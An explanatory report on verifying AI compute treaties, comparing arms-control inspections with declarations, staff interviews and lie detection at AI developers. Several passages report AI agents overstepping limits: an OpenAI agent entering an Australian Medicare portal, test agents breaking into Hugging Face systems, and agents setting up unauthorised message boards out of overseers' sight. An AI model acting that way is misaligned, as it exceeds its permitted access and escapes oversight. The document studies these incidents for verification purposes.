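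The old Syrian government declared fewer than thirty sites in its chemical weapons programme. Since the new authorities admitted inspectors in March 2025, the OPCW has said that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. Most of these are only suspected, and some evidence is probably lost, partly because Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of the old government's fall. Still, inspectors had worked for eleven years from a list that may have omitted most of the sites they needed to see.

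### Definitions chosen to exclude

Iraq said that ten people had done defensive biological research from 1985 until autumn 1990. By calling it defensive, Iraq implied that it had no stocks or weapons to hand over. Ten was apparently the right number for the end of 1985, but the group soon grew, and Iraq built a factory for it.

A party can also exclude an item from a prohibited category while reporting the facts about it accurately. Iraq was allowed missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, and it declared the Al Samoud as a permitted design. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002), Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM, pointed out that Iraq's own filings listed 13 test flights beyond the limit, the longest 183 kilometres. Inspectors therefore did not need a defector or a satellite to learn that the missile had exceeded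 the limit. After a panel of experts examined the missile in February 2003, the UN ordered its destruction.

DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.576 million for V3 is a milder case, because the company disclosed what the figure left out. Still, a regulator that lets each developer decide what counts as "training" will get figures that are accurate but can't be compared.

### Late filing

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed large quantities of banned weapons and equipment, and it did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. Iraq broke the rules by acting alone, but the weapons really were gone. After the delay, UNSCOM had to reconstruct the quantities from fragments and from the word of a government that had already lied to it. The false count of 89 missiles was possible only because no inspector had been there to record how many were destroyed.

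OpenAI was recently late to disclose an incident involving one of its agents. In June 2026 the agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The disclosure was late partly because OpenAI did not know for about two months what its agent had done, and partly because it then took another 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out, to tell the government.

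Reporting deadlines usually address only the second delay, between discovery and reporting. Had New York's 72-hour limit been in force and covered this incident, it would have expired before 10 September even if OpenAI had found out on the last day of August. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident doesn't shorten the two months before discovery, and it slightly favours companies that don't look hard for incidents. A treaty would need to add a duty to keep activity logs and review them at fixed intervals.

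The verifier can't distinguish a late declaration from an omission until the declaration arrives. Once it does, the inspected party can always say that it had been about to file.

### Honest error

South Africa is the main example of a state that had a secret and still persuaded inspectors that its list of nuclear material was complete. It built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its first declaration listed its nuclear material, as the rules required, but did not mention the weapons that some of the material had come from. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme in March 1993.

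The IAEA then had to judge whether South Africa had kept back any highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors worked through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, estimated how much the plant could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock. Early calculations did not balance, which could have meant that some uranium was hidden or that the records were imprecise, as the plant was old and its operators had never expected an audit. South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked, within reason, and made staff from the former programme available. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration, but it did not claim to have proved that nothing was missing.

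South Africa had destroyed most of its weapon designs before the disclosure but had kept the production records. Inspectors needed those records to establish how much uranium had gone in and come out, and they had no use for the designs.

Inspectors can look at the direction of errors and the timing of corrections for signs that a mistake is honest. Honest mistakes should fall in both directions, sometimes making the declared stock too large, whereas a cheat's errors tend to hide whatever it most wants to keep. The timing of corrections is stronger evidence. The United Nations report noted that, for most of the months it covered, Iraq gave new information about its missiles mainly when UNSCOM clearly had it from another source. A party that corrects its own list before anyone asks has given up a chance to conceal something. This test can mislead, because an honest organisation with bad records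 may also discover its mistakes only when an inspector points them out.

The European Union's 30% tolerance for compute estimates allows for honest error in AI declarations too. A developer whose run exceeded the threshold by 20% could in good faith file an estimate 16% below the threshold, so an estimate that close to it shows very little about the developer's intentions.

### The same failures in AI

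| Failure | What it might look like in AI | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | Understated training compute, or a run with the wrong label | Chip-hours, electricity records, a partial re-run |
| Omission | Work on undeclared chips | Sales records, satellite images, insiders |
| Excluding definition | One project counted as several small runs | A rule that adds up all the work behind one model |
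| Late filing | An incident reported after the logs are gone | Logs held by another company |
| Honest error | Miscounted chips or a poor estimate of operations | A second estimate by another method |

An understated run is the closest parallel to North Korea's plutonium figure, and the verifier would again want evidence that the declarer did not write. Suppose a developer reports 10^24 FLOP for a run that really took 10^25. The run would have occupied chips for about ten times as long as the declaration implies, and an electricity supplier or cloud provider may have its own record of that. The finished model's size and abilities also make certain compute figures implausible. But nothing in a finished model indicates the compute used as reliably as americium dates plutonium. Better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less compute, so a developer accused of understating a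 run can say, perhaps truthfully, that it was unusually efficient.

A data centre could account for every chip-hour and still label a forbidden training run as something else. Iraq's earlier declarations similarly listed biological bombs as chemical ones, so the number of bombs could be right while the contents were wrong. Compute accounting catches missing hours, but to catch a false label, someone has to examine the code and data or question the people who ran the job.

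Splitting a training run to avoid a compute limit is mostly a problem with how the treaty is worded. If the treaty limits each run separately, a developer can formally comply by training one model in several stages. The treaty can close this gap by counting all the compute that contributed to a model, but then the developer has to report where earlier versions and machine-generated training data came from. Those claims would be harder to verify than a chip count.

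Moving work to undeclared chips is the most serious of these failures. Baker and colleagues include in this category hidden data centres and large numbers of chips spread across many sites.

### How many chips could be missing

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a hidden cluster could contain at most about a million chips. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with risks of human extinction, and use data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave only around a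 million that could be in a hidden cluster.

A million chips would be a very large allowance. If each were equal to an H100, running them all for ninety days at 40% of peak speed would give about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3,000 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. The hidden data centre in the running example, with its 100,000 H100-equivalents, would use only a tenth of the allowance.

Even that limit depends on two assumptions. One is that further tracing would reduce the 4.5 million to about one million, which nobody has yet shown. The other is that chips with a known owner aren't in a hidden cluster, but a known owner doesn't establish a chip's location. The facilities Epoch has identified hold only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large ones. A government that controls its companies could fill a secret site with chips listed in the statistics under a well-known name. The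 estimate is more useful against smugglers and unknown buyers than against a state that cheats together with its largest developers. Against such a state, the verifier would have to ask the known owners to show it their chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten also ask how small a site can be before outsiders stop noticing it. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment unusual for a building of its size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed those below. At 100 H100-equivalents, everything fits into a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling outside. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although the upper end would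 be difficult to conceal. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that they have not studied deliberate concealment in depth.

### A true denial that nobody could confirm

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to declare everything. Iraq responded on 7 December with a declaration that the National Security Archive puts at 12,000 pages. In it, Iraq claimed that it had possessed no weapons of mass destruction when inspectors left in 1998 and had made none since.

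Twelve days later Blix told the Council that his inspectors could neither confirm nor disprove this. Much of the declaration repeated earlier ones. In January he called it "rich in volume but poor in new information about weapons issues", according to the United Nations' *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*. His open questions included 550 mustard gas shells that Iraq said it had lost, and the biological agents it said it had destroyed in 1991. He had indications that Iraq's account might be wrong in a few cases, including anthrax, but most of the questions were open because Iraq had too little evidence to support its answers. Blix wanted documents, testimony from people who had taken part, or physical remains such as destroyed warheads.

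Senior American officials quickly rejected the declaration, and the invasion began in March 2003. Some of the case against Iraq came from an informant known as "Curveball", who had invented his story. The Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons after the invasion and reported its findings in 2004. According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. The investigators found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. In testimony quoted by Arms Control Today, Charles Duelfer, who led the group, said that the stocks "do not exist", apart from occasional finds of munitions from before 1991. Iraq's count of zero was therefore strictly wrong, probably because everybody had forgotten these old munitions.

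The Iraq Survey Group found that, until the war, Iraq kept giving the UN false details about the destruction of its biological agents. Its intelligence service had kept a set of undeclared laboratories, and one official had kept bacterial samples until 2003. The declaration was therefore incomplete, but its most important claim, that Iraq had no current stocks, was essentially true.

Iraq's record made it reasonable to doubt the denial, but a lack of proof was not evidence of weapons, and Blix took care not to treat it as such. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. North Korea's refusal in 1993 supports that rule. But it would be unsafe to extend it to a party that gives inspectors access and still can't produce the evidence. By December 2002 Blix's teams were getting prompt access to the sites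 they had chosen, but Iraq could not supply reliable records of destruction it had carried out in secret eleven years earlier.

An innocent party can't directly show that it has no undeclared sites, because the verifier can't search everywhere. Extra access and good records help, as they did in South Africa, but the party must have been keeping those records before anyone asked for them.

AI companies are already creating gaps of this kind. Many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace are probably in the server rooms of smaller companies, and others may have been resold or scrapped with little paperwork, since no treaty required any. Suppose a future verifier asks a state what happened to 30,000 chips that one of its companies bought in 2023. If the company resold them through a dealer that has since closed, the state's honest answer may sound just like Iraq's answer about the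 550 shells.

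## Interviews with personnel

People may remember what happened even when the records are gone. Blix asked Iraq for testimony from people who had taken part in its weapons programmes, as well as for documents. A verifier tracing 30,000 resold chips could question the purchasing manager who dealt with the buyer and the technicians who removed the chips from their racks.

A verification interview follows rules that both sides have agreed. Interrogators can usually detain or punish the person in front of them, but a verifier can only report a refusal to answer. The interview is used to examine the person's employer, whereas in a security-clearance interview a government asks an applicant about debts and foreign contacts to decide whether to trust them with secrets. A state hiding a data centre would probably use clearance interviews to pick the staff for it, so the verifier should expect those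 people to be good at keeping quiet.

Interviews can be hard to separate from whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues distinguish the two by intention. A whistleblower means to reveal a violation, whereas an interviewee may reveal one by accident. But an engineer who came to answer routine questions may decide to report a violation once alone with the interviewer. If all the engineer's colleagues must be interviewed too, attending an interview doesn't identify the engineer as a whistleblower.

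### Why a false account is hard to keep up

Suppose a state runs a forbidden training job in a declared data centre and registers it as a weather simulation, so the chip-hours add up. Baker and colleagues would find it suspicious if a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of compute on the weather, but the verifier needs stronger evidence. It therefore separately questions the engineer who ran the job, the administrator who manages the storage, and the meteorologist who supposedly received the results. It asks them what area the simulation covered, how large the output files were, and why the job stopped for two days in May.

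Honest staff can answer from memory, while staff who are hiding something need a script that covers questions they haven't seen. Their answers also have to agree with each other and with the job logs, storage bills and holiday calendar. If the verifier asks again six months later, they have to remember what they said the first time.

A false story is harder to keep consistent when more people have to tell it. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs whose answers the verifier can compare, so three people give three pairs and twenty give 190. Interviews are therefore likely to work better against a large training run than against a small research project. Scher points out that a lot of algorithmic research needs very few chips. Three researchers working at that scale could easily agree on a story.

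A contradiction doesn't prove that anybody lied, because honest people also misremember. Suppose two honest colleagues agree on a given detail 90% of the time, while two liars agree on an unrehearsed detail 80% of the time. Over ten details, the liars would contradict each other at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and the honest pair would do so with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A verifier that treated every contradiction as a violation would therefore accuse many innocent people.

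The contradiction is more useful for deciding where to look next. If the engineer remembers 40 terabytes of output and the administrator remembers almost none, the verifier can ask for the storage bill for May. Without the interviews, the verifier would have had no reason to pick that bill out of thousands.

### From Bohn to the chemical weapons inspectors

The idea of interviewing personnel for verification predates the treaties that use it. Around 1960 Lewis Bohn, an American arms control analyst, proposed that inspectors find out what people know as well as what they possess, an approach he called non-physical inspection. A state can't build a bomb without many people learning something about the work, even if it can hide the bomb itself in a cellar.

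The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors the right to interview any of a facility's personnel to establish relevant facts. Under its Verification Annex, representatives of the inspected state are present at these interviews, and inspectors may request only information they need for the inspection. The state can object to a question it considers irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team submits the question in writing and the state replies instead of the employee. Inspectors can record any refusal, with the state's explanation, in the part of their report on cooperation.

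These rules protect a chemical company's trade secrets well but do little to protect an employee who wants to contradict the official sitting beside them. They also cover only staff at the facility under inspection.

In November 2002, the Security Council set much stronger rules for Iraq. Inspectors could interview anyone, anywhere they chose, without an Iraqi observer present, and could take the person and their family abroad for the interview. Iraq accepted these rules under threat of invasion, so its acceptance is weak evidence of what the United States or China would sign.

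Scher's proposal for AI is closer to the chemical weapons model. Verifiers would interview researchers with the skills and resources to do forbidden work, along with relevant officials, to try to find out whether the researchers had done any since the rules took effect. A researcher's own country might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by the verifiers. Scher ranks interviews fourth among his eight ways of dealing with covert projects, behind whistleblowers and two kinds of intelligence gathering.

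### Designing an interview for AI staff

The verifier first needs a list of personnel, which the inspected party normally writes. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check that the list is real. The verifier can compare it with publications and social media, and can test whether people have the knowledge their supposed jobs require, for example by asking the engineer in charge of chip failures to describe the last one. It can also check whether the headcount is normal for the work. The papers describing OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, so a company that claimed to have trained a comparable model with forty people would need to explain how. However, the companies counted contributors differently, and such a small team may become plausible as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

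A party might leave people off the list or send impostors, but everybody who takes part in the deception could also report it.

The verifier should choose the interviewees itself, partly at random and partly by role. Questioning everyone is impractical at the largest suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that Amazon's cloud division and the chip maker TSMC each have around 100,000 employees, and suggest concentrating on the most relevant staff, although this would somewhat reduce coverage.

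The location of interviews matters because a state can bug a company's meeting rooms and its employees' phones. Baker and colleagues propose using a building near the employer's offices that the verifier physically secures and that whistleblowers could also visit.

The employer wants a representative in the interview to stop the verifier from asking for trade secrets, but that representative also hears whatever the employee says. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree in advance on what the verifier may ask or tell an employee, and that the employer can afterwards ask its staff whether the verifier tried to go beyond this. The employer can then rely on its employees, rather than a representative, to protect its secrets. However, the employer can also debrief the first interviewee and coach the second, so it would help for the verifier to question several people at the same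 time.

The parties could agree that interviewees may describe a possible violation in general terms and give enough information to investigate it, but may not transfer models, data or code outside secure equipment. Interviewers could then ask "Did the March run use more chips than this?" but not "How did you stop the run from becoming unstable?", because the answer to the second question would be commercially valuable to a competitor.

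Wasil and colleagues propose semi-structured interviews with key personnel at AI developers to draw out security-relevant concerns. The interviewer covers a fixed list of topics but is free to ask follow-up questions. The fixed topics make it easy to compare answers across people, and interviewees cannot fully rehearse their answers to the follow-ups. In the proposal, the interviews are part of a wider inspection that also reviews code, assesses safety culture and checks whether the developer has kept its safety commitments. Such interviews are hard to reconcile with a narrow agreed scope, because a treaty that listed every permitted question would let the inspected party rehearse its answers. It would be better for the treaty to fix the topics and the forbidden subjects, and leave the wording of questions to the interviewer.

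The verifier needs a record to compare answers given months apart, but a recording identifies the speaker. One compromise would be to keep written notes in the verifier's building, with code numbers in place of names. The record should also show whom the verifier asked for, who came and which questions the employer blocked, since the verifier may learn more from a pattern of absences than from the answers.

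### The employee checks the declaration

An employee may know something that contradicts a declaration without knowing that anyone has broken a rule. Most staff never see what their employer has declared. Baker and colleagues describe a fairly low-tech procedure that lets them check it without showing it to the verifier:

1. The employer loads part of its declaration onto a personal computer, such as the training code and a table of how much compute each project received. Model weights generally need a computing cluster, so they stay out.
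2. The verifier takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character. It compares the string with the hash of what the employer has declared elsewhere, so the employer can't show its staff a true version and file a false one.
3. The employee reads the entries about their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard.
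4. In the interview, the employee tells the verifier whether the entries are right.

Suppose an engineer knows that her project used 20,000 H100s for six weeks, but the table lists 5,000. The difference is about 15 million chip-hours, which at 40% of peak speed is enough for roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. She only has to say that the number is wrong, which she can do without knowing the limit, suspecting her employer of anything, or revealing what the project was for.

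The verifier could also ask an employee for a figure that should match the declaration, without showing her the entry first. This seems the better test when she might be an accomplice, because it is very easy to falsely confirm an entry she has been shown. With either method, both sides have to trust the computer. A hidden screen recorder, for example, would show the employer which entries each person had lingered over.

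The check can catch false entries about work that an employee knows, and omissions if employees look for their own project and don't find it. It fails if the employer shows each person only true entries, or if everyone who would notice the errors is loyal to the employer. Baker and colleagues concede that a party with enough compartmentalisation and loyalty might get all its accomplices to lie.

### What outsiders have tried at AI companies

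The closest thing to a verification interview at an AI company so far took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then let two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms.

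The investigation covered seven agreed questions and a date range that OpenAI set. METR could ask for data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. METR could describe the general terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the published report. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

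METR asked to speak with researchers who were investigating the incident, and spoke with nine of them "in some depth". In describing the setup, METR doesn't say who chose the nine. This matters to a verifier because a company that picks the interviewees can leave out whoever knows most.

Even so, several researchers told METR something that the files did not show, which was that the models had tended to create improvised, unauthorised message boards since at least May. The period under investigation began on 26 June, and virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Staff who had been there longer could connect the incident to a pattern that began before the agreed dates.

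METR also asked staff how they had put together the data it was using. METR had started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a partly overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. An AI verifier should also ask "How did you decide what to include?", because the question tests whether a register is complete and is easy to answer for somebody who compiled it honestly.

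But METR was there at OpenAI's invitation. It took no payment, though OpenAI gave it free use of its models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. A treaty inspector with a right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations, but would probably find staff less helpful.

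Other reviews have relied on different kinds of access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, also drew on evidence from METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. For that earlier review, METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the sabotage report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such answers can be valuable, but a company can agree on them internally first, which makes them more like an extended declaration than separate testimony. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment published in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. Large developers will evidently accept some outside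 scrutiny when they can negotiate the terms.

Researchers will also talk about sensitive matters if they feel safe. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, some of them at leading AI companies, for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked about the automation of AI research, its risks and possible red lines for regulators. They recorded the calls on Google Meet and transcribed them with software, which was fine for an academic study but would be too risky for a verifier whose notes a government might want to steal.

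Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be effective and cite strong precedent, whereas Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Experience at AI companies fits the more cautious view. The interviewees there had volunteered or were helping their employer with an inquiry it had invited, so their interviews did not test whether the method works on staff whom a state has ordered to lie.

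### Which questions could reach the hidden site

Baker and colleagues list the kinds of employees who would know about undeclared compute. The table divides the 300 people at the hidden eleventh data centre into groups like these, using invented numbers.

| Group at the hidden site | People | What they would know | A question that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers | 40 | That a large training run took place | Where have you worked since the agreement took effect, and who can confirm it? |
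| Data centre operators | 90 | The number of chips and how busy they are | Which buildings have you had access to this year? |
| Maintenance contractors | 70 | The address, the cooling and the cabling | What is the largest cooling system you have serviced? |
| Guards | 60 | Who comes and goes | What kind of site do you guard, and for whom? |
| Purchasing, finance and legal staff | 25 | Orders, leases and invoices | Have you bought equipment for an address that isn't on this list? |
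| Managers and officials | 15 | The purpose of the site and the order to conceal it | Who decides which sites go into the register? |

Only the managers and some of the researchers at a secret site would necessarily know that it breaks an agreement. A guard may believe that he is guarding a bank's computers, so the verifier should ask him about the building rather than the treaty. If the verifier asks an official directly whether there is an undeclared site, the official will give the denial that the state has prepared.

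None of the 300 is on the verifier's list. The verifier can more easily reach people at the ten declared sites who know part of what happened. A technician may have spent a month installing racks somewhere else. A purchasing clerk may have ordered twelve transformers for a site that needed ten. An engineer may have received a partly trained model and would notice, when checking the declaration, that no declared run could have produced it. Somebody may wonder where six former teammates went. Asking "Who has left your team in the past year, and where are they now?" is harmless to most people and could lead the verifier straight to the hidden site.

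The chance of finding a lead depends heavily on who is interviewed. Suppose the declared sites employ 4,000 people, of whom 40 know something useful about a hidden site, and half of those would mention it if asked. One hundred random interviews would then have about a 39% chance of producing a lead. Now suppose 30 of the 40 are among the 200 people who work in purchasing and installation or who recently changed teams. Forty random interviews within that group would have about a 96% chance of producing a lead. The state could anticipate this and build the hidden site with separate contractors and suppliers, so that nobody at the declared sites knows anything about it.

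To counter that, the verifier would need a list of people that doesn't come from any declared site. Scher estimates that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter for frontier AI, few enough for a verifier to compile many of their names from papers, conference programmes and university records. If 5,000 of them live in the suspected state, including the 40 at the hidden site, 300 random interviews would have about a 91% chance of reaching at least one of the 40. The verifier would need a broader right to interview people than the Chemical Weapons Convention grants, because it would be calling in people who may have no connection with a declared facility.

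A researcher from a hidden site would come to the interview with a cover story, probably an ordinary job at a university or software company. The verifier can check the story by interviewing the supposed colleagues separately and asking where the researcher sits and what they worked on last month. If the researcher doesn't come to the interview, and neither the state nor their last known employer can say where they work, the verifier can treat the missing researcher as a lead.

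## How well interviews detect deception

Psychologists have found that people are very bad at detecting lies from behaviour, such as a researcher's facial expressions and voice. Interviewers have done much better, at least in experiments, when they built their questions around evidence, which here could include records and colleagues' accounts.

### Reading the person

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether somebody was lying. The judges decided in real time, with no training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, which suggests that people tend to believe what they hear.

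These judges therefore believed that 47% of the liars and 39% of the honest people were lying. A verdict of "lying" multiplies the odds that somebody is lying by only 1.2, the ratio of those two figures.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual judges, in which experienced judges did no better than novices. The best scored about 75%, no better than the luckiest guesser would have done.

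In a typical experiment, students tell the truth or lie about their opinions or something they have witnessed, and other people watch the recordings and judge who is lying. In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) concluded that viewers make mistakes mostly because there is too little to see, rather than because they look for the wrong signs. Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying, and most had no link with deception, while the rest had only weak links. Still, people in very different cultures believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. Vendors will probably offer a verification agency training in body language, which Levine (2018) points out is easy to sell because of these beliefs.

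Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly want to be believed look deceptive, even when they are honest. An engineer hiding a data centre has much more to lose than a student lying about an opinion, so her lies might be easier to spot. But an honest engineer whose answers could bring sanctions on her country also has good reason to be nervous, and she might look deceptive too.

Software can't yet detect deception reliably. In 2024 von Schenk and colleagues trained a language model on written statements about weekend plans, and it labelled about 67% of them correctly. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, had language models act as human judges. In one comparison, the models caught about 86% of lies but recognised only about 20% of truths, which would mean wrongly accusing about four in five honest people. The average of the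 two rates is 53%, roughly the human score. Neither team tested people whose government had rehearsed them for months.

### Catching the lie with evidence

Hartwig and Bond argue that making liars and honest people behave differently is more promising than teaching interviewers what to look for. Withholding evidence is one way to create that difference.

Suppose a haulage company's records show that a truck took forty crates of chips from a declared data centre to a warehouse that isn't on the register. The interviewer asks the logistics manager to describe last spring's shipments, without mentioning the truck. She then asks whether anything went to an address outside the ten declared sites, and shows him the delivery record only after he has answered. An honest manager who remembers the shipment has no reason to leave it out, but one who is hiding it doesn't know what evidence she has, so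 he will often avoid the subject or deny it. If she had shown him the record first, he could have explained it away by saying that the crates held broken chips being sent for scrap.

In 2006, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the technique of holding back evidence on 82 police trainees, each of whom questioned one suspect about a staged theft. Trainees who had learned the technique judged about 85% of suspects correctly, against 56% for the others. If they misjudged liars and honest suspects equally often, their verdict of "lying" multiplied the odds that a suspect was lying by almost 6. A 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig, Granhag and Luke also found that liars contradicted the evidence more when interviewers disclosed it late. However, a small group of researchers did much of this work, and their suspects had far less time to prepare than a state would give its employees.

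The technique also requires the interviewer to have evidence to withhold. In the 2006 experiment, interviewers had evidence against every suspect, but a verifier has none against most employees. The verifier can't use the state's declaration, because the state has already prepared its staff for questions about it. Sales ledgers, satellite images and colleagues' answers are more useful. Each piece of evidence probably works only once, because the interviewee will tell his employer what the interviewer showed him. This is another reason to question people on the same day.

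Withheld evidence is a good way to follow up a lead, but it can't help search through thousands of people the verifier knows nothing about.

### Ten spies among ten thousand

A verifier might consider using a polygraph for that kind of search. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and the American government uses it to screen staff in sensitive jobs. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the evidence and works through an example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies.

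The committee gave its imaginary test an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the probability that the test rates a random liar as more suspicious than a random honest person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was generous. The median in laboratory studies was 0.86, and the committee thought that such studies overstate how well the polygraph works in practice. An examiner can set the test to fail more people or fewer:

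| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass | Innocent people who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

On the sensitive setting the test catches 80% of spies and wrongly fails 16% of everyone else. That sounds respectable, but innocent people outnumber spies by 999 to one, and 16% of 9,990 is far more than 80% of ten. The arithmetic is simplest in odds:

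odds after failing = odds before × (share of liars who fail ÷ share of honest people who fail)

= 1/999 × (0.80 ÷ 0.16) ≈ 1/200

About one in 200 of the people who fail the test is a spy. If half of the 10,000 were spies, the same test at the same setting would catch 4,000 of them and wrongly fail 800 other people, so 83% of those who failed would be spies. A test that looks excellent in an experiment where half the participants are lying can therefore be nearly useless in a workforce where almost nobody is.

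The strict setting produces fewer false alarms, but eight of the ten spies pass.

Suppose the verifier screens the 5,000 AI researchers in the suspected state, of whom 40 work at the hidden site. On the sensitive setting, 32 of the 40 would fail, along with about 794 innocent researchers. That makes about 826 failures, compared with about 800 in a state with no hidden site. The number of failures would typically vary by about 26 through chance alone, so the verifier couldn't reliably use it to tell the two states apart.

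There are reasons to expect even worse results. An examiner investigating a theft can ask about that theft, whereas screening requires vague questions. If the rules are unclear, an honest researcher would find it hard to answer "Have you done any forbidden research since the agreement began?" The committee also cites evidence that honest people can respond like liars when they belong to a stigmatised group or know that the examiner suspects them. Either could easily be true of a Chinese engineer facing an American inspector, or the reverse. People can also learn to alter every bodily response that the polygraph measures. A state could train the 40 researchers on its secret project to do this, while the other 4,960 would be untrained.

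### What a weak signal is good for

The committee advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. It compared this with medicine, where doctors follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but worried that no such second test exists for detecting spies.

An AI verifier may be better off, because it can check a researcher's cover story against payrolls, building access logs and the accounts of supposed colleagues. Suppose such a check exposes 90% of liars and wrongly implicates 1% of honest people. Running it on the 826 researchers who failed the polygraph would expose about 29 liars and wrongly implicate about eight honest people. Running it on all 5,000 without a polygraph would expose 36 liars and wrongly implicate about 50 honest people. Using the polygraph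 first therefore saves more than 4,000 checks but misses seven more liars. This is worth considering only if each check is expensive, and the figures assume that the 40 liars haven't learned to beat the polygraph.

An interviewer's impression isn't worth using even to choose which staff to follow up on. At the rates Bond and DePaulo found, the verifier would follow up on 39% of the honest staff to catch 47% of the liars, which is hardly better than drawing names at random.

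A test that is bad at detecting lies can still produce confessions. The National Research Council found many anecdotes of people making admissions during polygraph examinations, but no evidence that a working polygraph draws out more admissions than a nonworking one that the person believes is real. The effect lasts only as long as people believe the test works. Officials may come to believe this too, and relax other precautions because everybody has passed. A verifier, for example, might stop looking for a hidden site after 5,000 researchers had passed.

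Scher suggests that governments sponsor research into lie detection, because a reliable method would make interviews and leaders' public statements more credible. He thinks even weak signals could prompt further investigation, but he ranks lie detection seventh of his eight mechanisms for dealing with covert projects. Baker and colleagues agree that more reliable technology could make interviews fairly robust, but they decline to recommend developing it because of its potential for abuse.

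Baker and colleagues don't explain how lie detectors could be abused, but a government with a reliable one could ask every official whether they were loyal. It could also ask every engineer who had visited the verifier what they had said there, which would destroy the confidentiality that interviews and whistleblower channels rely on. The technology could leave verifiers worse off, because the inspected state can question its own staff at any time, while the verifier sees them perhaps once a year.

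### Iraq, 2002–2003

The interviews in Iraq show how a state can obstruct questioning even when inspectors have the right to see anyone in private, inside or outside the country. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (April 2003), written after the invasion, Blix recalled that interviews had always been "somewhat problematic" because people knew what the regime wanted them to say.

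Most people whom inspectors in Iraq asked for private interviews refused to talk without a witness. In late January 2003 an IAEA team flew to a site in northern Iraq for a private interview. According to an IAEA press statement, the person declined to speak alone, and the team went ahead with an Iraqi monitoring official in the room. By 28 January UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and had held none, according to another IAEA statement. One person had arrived with an Iraqi official at the hotel where the inspectors were waiting.

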